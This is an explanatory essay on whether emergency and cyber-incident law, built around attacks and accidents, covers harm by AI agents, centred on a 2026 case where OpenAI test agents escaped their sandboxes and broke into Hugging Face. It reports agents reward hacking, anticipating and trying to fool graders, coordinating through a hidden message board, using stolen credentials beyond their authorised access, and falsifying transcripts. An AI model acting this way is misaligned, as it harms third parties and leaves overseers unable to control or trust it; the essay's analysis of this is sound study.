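# Autonomous AI misbehaviour as an incident category that response law lacks

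## How response law sorts incidents by cause

Response law consists of the statutes, directives and plans that set out who may act in an emergency or security incident, what powers they have, and what triggers their involvement. It covers events as different as house fires, chemical explosions and computer break-ins, and much of it depends on what caused the event. Officials treat an event as an attack if a person, group or state caused the harm on purpose, and as an accident if the harm was unintended and came from error, failure or chance. This classification affects which agency leads, which powers its officers may use, whether investigators look for a culprit or a cause, and who must be notified.

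AI systems have begun to cause incidents that fit poorly in either class. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The law sorted incidents by cause long before AI existed, and fire is the easiest example to follow.

### Two warehouse fires

On 7 April 2026 a fire destroyed a 1.2 million-square-foot warehouse in Ontario, California, causing about $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a 29-year-old man lit pallets of paper goods inside and filmed himself doing it. According to the Justice Department's *Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires*, investigators came from the FBI, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and the city's police and fire departments. A federal prosecutor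 from a national security division is handling the federal case, and the county's district attorney is pursuing a separate case under state law. The suspect pleaded not guilty, as FOX LA's *Chamel Abdulkarim* reported.

In January 2023 investigators finished work on another warehouse fire, in Evansville, Indiana. The team resembled the one in Ontario, with city fire and police departments, the state fire marshal and ATF agents. They examined the scene for about a week and concluded that an electrical accident had started the fire, then held a closing briefing and ended the investigation. ATF's *Investigators Determine Cause of Evansville Fire* (2023) mentions no prosecutor, suspect or FBI agent.

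Burnt stock looks much the same whatever caused the fire, so the cause could not determine who came on the first day, only who stayed and what they did next. ATF's *National Response Team*, a brochure on the bureau's travelling squad of senior fire investigators, describes a team that first finds the origin and cause, then gathers evidence in cases of arson or bombing. The federal arson provision in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* applies to whoever "maliciously damages or destroys" by fire a building used in interstate commerce, and it carries five to 20 years in prison. An electrical fault involves no malice, so the provision does not cover a fire caused by one, however large the loss.

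Officials' powers also differ by cause, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in two arson cases from Michigan. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court held that officials need no warrant to enter a building to fight a fire, and that once inside they may stay for a reasonable time to look for the cause. At that stage, their powers are the same however the fire began.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984) dealt with what comes later. Firefighters had put out a blaze at a Detroit house by about seven in the morning and left. Early that afternoon, with the owners away on a camping trip, arson investigators went in without a warrant. Under the basement stairs they found a crock pot wired to a timer. They then carried on upstairs, through drawers and closets. Justice Powell, writing for four of the nine justices, distinguished two kinds of warrant:

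- An administrative warrant is enough for finding out how a fire started. Officials need to show only that a fire of undetermined origin occurred and that their search will be reasonable in scope and timing.
- A criminal warrant is necessary for gathering evidence of a crime. Officials must show probable cause to believe that relevant evidence is on the premises.

The investigators in Detroit had neither. Powell reasoned that even a valid administrative search of the basement would not have covered the upper floors, because once investigators had traced the fire to the crock pot, any further search could only be for evidence of arson. A fifth justice, Stevens, agreed that the search was unlawful, but because nobody had tried to notify the owners. At an earlier stage of the Tyler case, in *People v. Tyler*, the Michigan Supreme Court had listed faulty wiring among the causes that investigators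 look for in an administrative search, and had said that the purpose of such a search is to prevent further fires.

### When officials disagree about the cause, or never find it

Classifying an incident early as a crime or an accident can damage the investigation that the other classification would require. On 17 April 2013 a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. Federal statute requires the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to investigate industrial chemical accidents (CBS News, *ATF Accused Of Blocking Investigation Of West Explosion*), but ATF and the state fire marshal treated the site as a crime scene for about five weeks. In written testimony to the Senate, the CSB (2013) reported that most of the surviving physical evidence left the site during those weeks. The board's chairman complained that the two agencies had barred it from conducting separate interviews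 and writing its own report because they believed an exclusively criminal investigation allowed only one version of events.

That account comes from one side of the dispute, but the fire marshal confirmed the ranking in a reply reported in Government Executive's *Despite Turf Fight, Chemical Board Continues Probe of Texas Explosion* (2013). The marshal counted the board among some 30 agencies that had assisted, and maintained that the criminal investigation "takes priority over all other investigations".

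Sometimes investigators cannot determine the cause. In December 2021, a fire killed an employee and destroyed about three quarters of a 1.5 million-square-foot distribution centre in North Carolina belonging to the shopping channel QVC. Investigators conducted 379 interviews over a year to determine whether the fire was accidental, natural or incendiary. ATF's *Investigators List Cause of QVC Fire as Undetermined* (2022) reports that they found no evidence of a crime and too little evidence to establish an exact cause.

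Classifying fires by cause is difficult partly because some categories depend on intent. NIST's *Incendiary Fire* defines an incendiary fire as one that somebody intentionally ignited where there should be no fire, a definition it takes from the standard American guide for fire investigators. Burn patterns can show where a fire began and perhaps what lit it, but investigators must infer separately whether a person meant to light it. According to the NFPA Journal (2020), the magazine of the association that publishes the guide, a proposal to delete the guide's chapter on classifying causes was based partly on the observation that applying the scientific method to such classification was problematic.

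### Cause-based and effects-based definitions

A cause-based definition is a legal trigger that depends on who or what caused an event. The arson provision is cause-based because it includes the word "maliciously". An effects-based definition depends only on the damage done or threatened. The rule that lets firefighters enter a burning building without a warrant is effects-based, as is PPD-41, the main American directive on cyber incidents.

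The White House directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to result in demonstrable harm to, among other things, national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Neither definition requires a culprit, and the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. The duty to notify also depends on effects, since whichever federal agency first learns of a cyber incident must rapidly tell the other relevant agencies.

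Cause matters again once the response to a significant incident begins. The FBI leads what the directive calls threat response, which includes collecting evidence, establishing who was behind the incident, and pursuing and disrupting them. The White House said the FBI leads because such incidents will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping the victim protect its systems, close vulnerabilities and recover. The two run at the same time, so repairs can start before anyone settles the cause, but threat response still presupposes an adversary.

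A cause-based trigger reserves the most intrusive powers and the heaviest penalties for events that warrant them, but officials must know or guess the cause before they can use it, and a wrong guess can spoil evidence. An effects-based trigger works from the first hour, but it leaves open whether responders should pursue a perpetrator or repair a fault, and someone must judge whether the harm meets the threshold while it is still unfolding.

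Some provisions are triggered by the material involved and aim at prevention. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional powers of the Attorney General*, federal officials may inspect the site of any accident or fire where they have reason to believe that explosives were involved, so that if the cause was accidental they can take precautions against similar accidents.

### AI agents and reward hacking

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. A language model alone only produces text. In an agent, surrounding software runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. The agents in OpenAI's tests had a command line, the programming language Python, a web browser and a way to install software. A person states the task and the agent works out the steps,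 so it can take a harmful step that nobody asked for.

The clearest case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not want. It arises from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader checks only what its designers thought to check, so training also reinforces any shortcut that passes.

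OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original; it could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the hidden copy was stored, used the flaw to reach the original program, and copied it exactly. The grader rewarded the copy. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. Nobody had told the agent to take control of the machine, or warned it that the task was impossible by ordinary means.

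When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that this kind of cheating became more frequent during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Its researchers also conceded that the boundary is hard to draw during training, because an unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants from a capable agent.

### Autonomous misbehaviour

Autonomous misbehaviour is goal-directed conduct by an AI system that does harm or breaks a rule and that no human ordered or intended.

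Conduct is directed at a goal when its steps serve some end and change when one of them fails, as the second agent's did when the website offered no setting for the time. This describes only behaviour and leaves open whether the system has experiences or could form an intention in the legal sense. The definition covers incidents of any size, and breaking a rule is enough even without damage. The copied library therefore qualifies, though no emergency official would hear of it.

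The condition that no human ordered or intended the act needs the most care. It applies only to the harmful step, since a person nearly always set the task. OpenAI chose to run cybersecurity tests with certain safeguards off, and afterwards described its models' intrusion as unintended. The victim took the same view, which counts for more because OpenAI has an obvious interest in that description. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Neither statement rules out carelessness, but an event the developer did not intend is still autonomous misbehaviour, even if the developer was badly at fault.

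Misuse, hijacking and malfunction are similar to autonomous misbehaviour but distinct from it. A swindler misuses a model by having it write emails that trick people into giving up their bank details. An outsider hijacks a company's agent by hiding instructions in a web page that cause it to send out customer files. A stock-keeping agent malfunctions when it misreads a date format and deletes the wrong month's orders. Misuse and hijacking fit the idea of an attack because the harm serves someone's purpose, while the deleted orders fit the idea of an accident because deleting them served no purpose. Some cases are harder to classify than these examples. A user who tells an agent to get hold of a document "whatever it takes", for instance, has neither ordered a break-in nor clearly ruled one out.

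Researchers on AI emergency planning had separated similar cases before the July 2026 incident. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios for the US government: a system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They recommended that the government name in advance the "triggers" that would activate a response plan. A year later, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) still found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control overlaps only partly with autonomous misbehaviour, since an agent can break rules on a machine that its developer could switch off at any time.

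Can response law built around attacks and accidents deal adequately with harm that an AI system causes in pursuit of a goal, when no person ordered or intended it? If not, should lawmakers add a separate category for such incidents or make the law's triggers depend only on effects?

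## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which locked out the last of them on 13 July. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was and reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

### The test and the early warning signs

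The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep each agent off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents could install software only through an internal package server, which fetched packages from the internet and stored shared copies.

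Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

OpenAI's agents had been probing the package server since the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried and failed to break through the server to reach them. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking any agent with a certain missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own until the server worked as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run found access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them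 to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion.

People inside the company noticed some of this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

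Late on 4 July, the volume of agent traffic crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' shared credentials, reported the flaw to the software's maker and brought up a clean copy, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the event as a break-in through faulty software and repaired the software. The agents still tended to look for such faults, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

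According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying post it published the same day, said "should have".

### From a message board to a break-in

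*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of what the agents did. According to the paper, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. About 95% of those that took part in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail the task if it used any other route. A person had therefore asked the agents to hack, but only against a practice target.

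On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that other agents were using the same package server and left a request for help where they would see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. That search led to the intrusion when some of them turned to Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal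 how the grader worked.

The break-in took five days from the first foothold outside OpenAI to the lockout:

- **9 July:** Agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact.
- **10 July:** An agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. OpenAI counted 14 working sets.
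- **11 July:** Early in the morning an agent found a weakness in the way Hugging Face processes datasets and used it to read confidential files. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% joined in.
- **12 July:** Agents obtained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, less than 13 hours after they had first run a command there. At around 01:30 UTC many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment.
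- **13 July:** The remaining agents copied source code and opened a draft change to one of the company's private code repositories, which never took effect. Hugging Face then revoked their access and had Modal shut them out of their outside base.

OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 separate actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents took far more from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI recorded that, besides the source code, they obtained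 credentials for production databases, a private key for the company's code repositories and dozens of keys to outside services, all of which a criminal could have used or sold.

Activity inside OpenAI continued after the lockout at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, which finally led it to shut the tests down.

### How the classification changed

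Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been predicting. The company knew how the intruder had got in, which credentials it had taken and how to keep it out, but not which model was behind it. It named two candidates, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both pointed to a person who had set out to use AI for hacking, and the company did not list an escaped developer test as a possibility. It told its users that it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies.

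The mistaken classification was reasonable on the evidence. Hugging Face could see stolen credentials, hidden control channels and steady attempts to gain wider access, all of which would also fit a criminal group. Commercial AI providers' safety filters also misclassified the company's own investigators. The filters blocked their requests to analyse the intruder's commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team switched to an open model on its own machines. Reporters followed the company's reading of the incident. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent "driving a cyberattack".

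OpenAI and Hugging Face at first investigated different parts of the same incident without knowing it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about its own package server led OpenAI to the ExploitGym agents, but nothing yet tied them to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

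The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The 19 July alert was internal, but it concerned OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation and described the incident as "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). The FBI declined to comment, Combs reported on 23 July (2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

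People described the intrusion in different ways even after its source was known. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), treated it as both an accident and an attack, stating that a malfunction during testing had "directly led to a cyberattack". The programmer Simon Willison also combined the two, calling it an "accidental attack" (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Many headlines said the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected that word in Scientific American, arguing that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated along the way. Kennedy's *Agentic containment escapes* (2026) used its title as the name for the intrusion and related incidents. Hugging Face still counted "attacker actions"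 in its reconstruction of 27 July, although it knew by then that the attack had come from a test.

Schneier asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the same intrusion, and predicted that this would have caused an international crisis. The thought experiment changes only the developer and keeps the agents' behaviour and the damage the same, so it isolates how much the reaction depended on who built the model and what people assumed about its purpose.

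OpenAI changed its description of the incident over the summer. In July it wrote mainly of a cyber incident. In its post of 26 August it called the event a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". By September, its web page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explained that the company had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and had since traced it to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways the company did not want. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and announced that it would add a protocol for misalignment to its incident response plan. The protocol will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

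Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt its servers and replaced its credentials before it knew any of this. Like the asset response under PPD-41, these repairs did not depend on the cause of the intrusion, but the report to law enforcement and the guess about what sort of person was behind the agents did depend on it.

### The outside investigation

Two of the three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

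OpenAI supplied a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had cut up to send. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. The first batch had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers objected that this was incomplete, and on their third visit they received nearly every transcript that involved the message board. They then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Based on that check, they believe that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

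The researchers could not read all the text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They spot-checked the results but found several errors only after some time. They also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Until the third visit, the researchers themselves mistook a recurring label on the board for the name of a project phase, when it was an agent's name.

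The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the researchers found that an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. The researchers could not question the research model that drove most of the intrusion, and they never learned why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July.

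The terms of the work also imposed limits. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, about matters such as the order of events and the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI set the period to cover. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in passages they mark. In a footnote to the version on METR's site, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

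OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. Neither side had fully checked the other's work. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July onward |
| Evidence | Its own systems and records, with outside security advisers | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI |
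| Why agents entered Hugging Face | To find solutions to the test tasks | Mainly to learn how the grader worked |
| OpenAI's handling of early signs | Described, with some failings conceded | Outside the scope |

The two accounts agree on the main sequence and on which model carried out most of the attack, but differ most clearly on motive. According to OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents broke in to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had their flags and regarded their tasks as impossible, so answers were of little use to them. OpenAI's post of 26 August comes close to this view, describing agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on motive because they traced the plan through the messages in which agents proposed it and assigned the work.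 In both accounts the agents were trying to get a better score, and neither investigation found a person who had wanted the break-in.

OpenAI is the only detailed source for events before 7 July and for what its staff knew and when. It is also the only one for its claim that its new monitoring, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reached that figure by testing the monitor afterwards on an incident it already understood. In live use, the monitor would have had to detect the behaviour for the first time, and someone would have had to act on the alert, which the on-call staff in June had not done.

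### The disclosures that followed

The Hugging Face intrusion was the worst of many incidents. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, after which the company paused the model. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and a few more accounts during other tests.

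In early September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI called that incident a "misalignment". Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organisations after reviewing its models' past activity online (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). In some cases, agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, which security teams would recognise as intrusion. In others, agents working in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and test data to outside services.

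After OpenAI's announcement, other AI companies disclosed troubling incidents of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (30 September 2026).

OpenAI coined the term "agent spam" for the mildest group of incidents in its September review, in which its models left posts on other people's websites and sometimes altered information there. These incidents are also the hardest to classify. OpenAI put them outside the traditional security categories, but the sites' owners may still have to clean up the pages.

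## What makes an incident an attack

Hugging Face used the word "attacker" before it knew where the agents came from, and kept using it after it found out. Whether the word fits depends on what counts as an attack, which usually requires an actor, a hostile purpose and a target. Much of response law also depends on attribution, which means tracing the act to someone responders can deter, arrest or strike back at.

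A purpose can be hostile without much malice. Most burglars have nothing against the householder. Burglary is hostile because the burglar knowingly overrides the owner's rights to get something. OpenAI's agents behaved in much the same way when they treated Hugging Face's access controls as obstacles to getting information about a grader. But no person chose to override those controls, so whether the intrusion had an actor and a purpose depends on whether a model can have purposes of its own.

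The target is usually easier to establish, though the victim is not always the target. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and crippled the American drug maker Merck, which was apparently not its intended target. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, singled out Hugging Face.

An incident can be an attack even if responders don't know who carried it out, as with an unsolved bombing. But until investigators attribute it to someone, there is nobody to arrest or threaten with retaliation.

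### Federal definitions of a cyber incident

The main federal definitions of a cyber incident require very little of what makes an incident an attack. The definition in the White House directive PPD-41 does not require a culprit. It can also cover a weakness that nobody has used yet, because a cyber incident "may include a vulnerability" that "could be exploited by a threat source". Under that wording, the flaw in OpenAI's package server could have qualified before any agent found it.

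The directive refers to an adversary in the tasks that agencies must carry out after any cyber incident, significant or not. Threat response includes pursuing the threat, "providing attribution", linking related incidents and finding further victims. Asset response involves helping the victim recover and looking for other organisations with the same weakness. Intelligence support includes the ability to "degrade or mitigate adversary threat capabilities". When the White House adviser Lisa Monaco announced the directive, she presented it as help with a question that companies and citizens kept asking: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

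PPD-41 is ten years old and appears to still be in force. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration planned to re-examine it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued in June, rescinded two older directives on the government's most sensitive systems but not PPD-41.

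For federal agencies' own security, Congress defined an incident in terms of authority. Under section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, an occurrence is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

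A break-in by an AI agent easily qualifies as an act "without lawful authority". Authority might come from the owner's consent, a statute or a court order, and stolen credentials provide none of these, even if they work. The test does not require proof of the intruder's intent. Still, the phrase suits conduct better than misfortune, since a flood that ruins a server room lacks lawful authority only because no flood ever has it. The wording suggests that something acted, but does not require that it be a person.

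The policy test covers much smaller events. If an agent at a federal department broke its sandbox rules by leaving notes for other agents on a shared server, that policy breach alone would be an incident. But the definition comes from a law on the security of federal information and of systems run by agencies or their contractors, so it did not apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face's own servers.

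The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) applies to private companies. It takes its basic definition of an incident from the homeland security title of the U.S. Code (2024), which again requires an occurrence that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority". That definition has no separate test for breaches of policy, so the agent with its forbidden notes would probably fall outside it. For CIRCIA's purposes, the U.S. Code also excludes events that threaten information or systems but don't yet jeopardise them. Companies will have to report only a "covered cyber incident", meaning a substantial one that affects a covered organisation in a critical infrastructure sector and meets criteria set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

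Those criteria are not final. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Once the rule takes effect, a covered organisation must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. In its 2024 proposal, CISA counted a substantial loss of confidentiality or a serious disruption of operations as reportable "regardless of cause".

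CIRCIA contains an exception that depends on someone's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code, the rule must exclude an incident "perpetrated in good faith" at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. This protects penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks. OpenAI could say that it ran its tests in good faith, but Hugging Face had made no such request for its own systems. It is less clear whether the exception covers OpenAI's own package server, but instructions to attack one flaw in a practice target are hard to read as a specific request to take over that server.

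### Terrorism and war in insurance

Insurance law comes much closer to the full idea of an attack. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks made insurers reluctant to cover terrorism. Under the Act, the federal government shares the largest losses with insurers, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General.

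The event must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and it must cause damage in the United States, with limited exceptions such as damage to American aircraft and embassies abroad. "An individual or individuals" must also have committed it as part of an effort "to coerce the civilian population" or to influence the government by coercion. The 2002 text also required them to act for a foreign person or interest, but Congress removed that condition in 2007. The Secretary may not certify an event whose insured property and casualty losses are $5 million or less, and no court can review the decision. The 2019 extension keeps the programme in force until the end of 2027.

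An intrusion by AI agents seeking a better test score fails two parts of this definition, because no individual committed it and nobody was trying to coerce anyone. A gang that steals data to sell also falls outside the definition, because its motive is money. The Act was meant to cover only a small part of hostile conduct, so its failure to cover autonomous misbehaviour is weak evidence of a gap specific to AI. A terrorist who directed a model to shut down a water system to force a change of policy could meet the definition, because it does not depend on the weapon used.

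War exclusions have the opposite function. They remove certain losses from an insurance policy, so a narrow reading helps the victim. The leading American case arose from NotPetya, malware that infected tens of thousands of Merck's computers. The company claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered any risk not excluded. Insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or their agents. The American and British governments had by then publicly blamed the Russian military.

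In *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Co.* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the policy exclusion for "hostile" or "warlike" acts required military action. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covers any government act that reflects ill will or a desire to harm, but the court read the word together with "warlike" and the long history of such clauses. A cyberattack that began with commercial accounting software did not qualify, even if a government had launched it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the appeal. The ruling is therefore one state intermediate court's reading of older policy wording, which insurers were already changing.

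In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Model clauses from the market's trade association define the excluded "cyber operation" as the use of a computer system "by or on behalf of a state" to disrupt, degrade or destroy information in another state, among other effects. Some versions also set out how to decide attribution, based mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state.

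That exclusion would not apply to a test that escaped from a private developer, so the victim would keep whatever cover the rest of the policy gave. It would be harder to decide whether the exclusion applied to a test that escaped from a government laboratory. A state agency would have been using the computers, but not in order to disrupt anything abroad, and the insurer and the victim would argue over whether "to disrupt" describes the state's aim or just the result.

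Outside war and terrorism, many policies do not address AI. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that traditional policies, such as malpractice and cyber insurance, already cover some of these losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Lior expects insurers to rewrite such policies only after a large loss.

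### One intrusion log with three origins

Suppose an American company finds a log of 17,000 actions on its servers, much like the one that Hugging Face analysed. An intruder uploaded a booby-trapped dataset, ran commands on a processing machine, collected credentials, spread to other systems, left decoy activity among the real steps and copied private source code. The company belongs to a critical infrastructure sector and will be covered by CIRCIA. Insured losses exceed $5 million, and every command in the log is the same in each of these cases:

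- A criminal directed the model and planned to sell the source code.
- A developer was testing the model, which escaped and broke in to improve its score.
- Investigators never find out who or what ran the model.

| Definition | Criminal directs the model | Developer's escaped test | No known origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident under PPD-41 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident under 44 U.S.C. 3552, if the servers were a federal agency's | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder had lawful authority |
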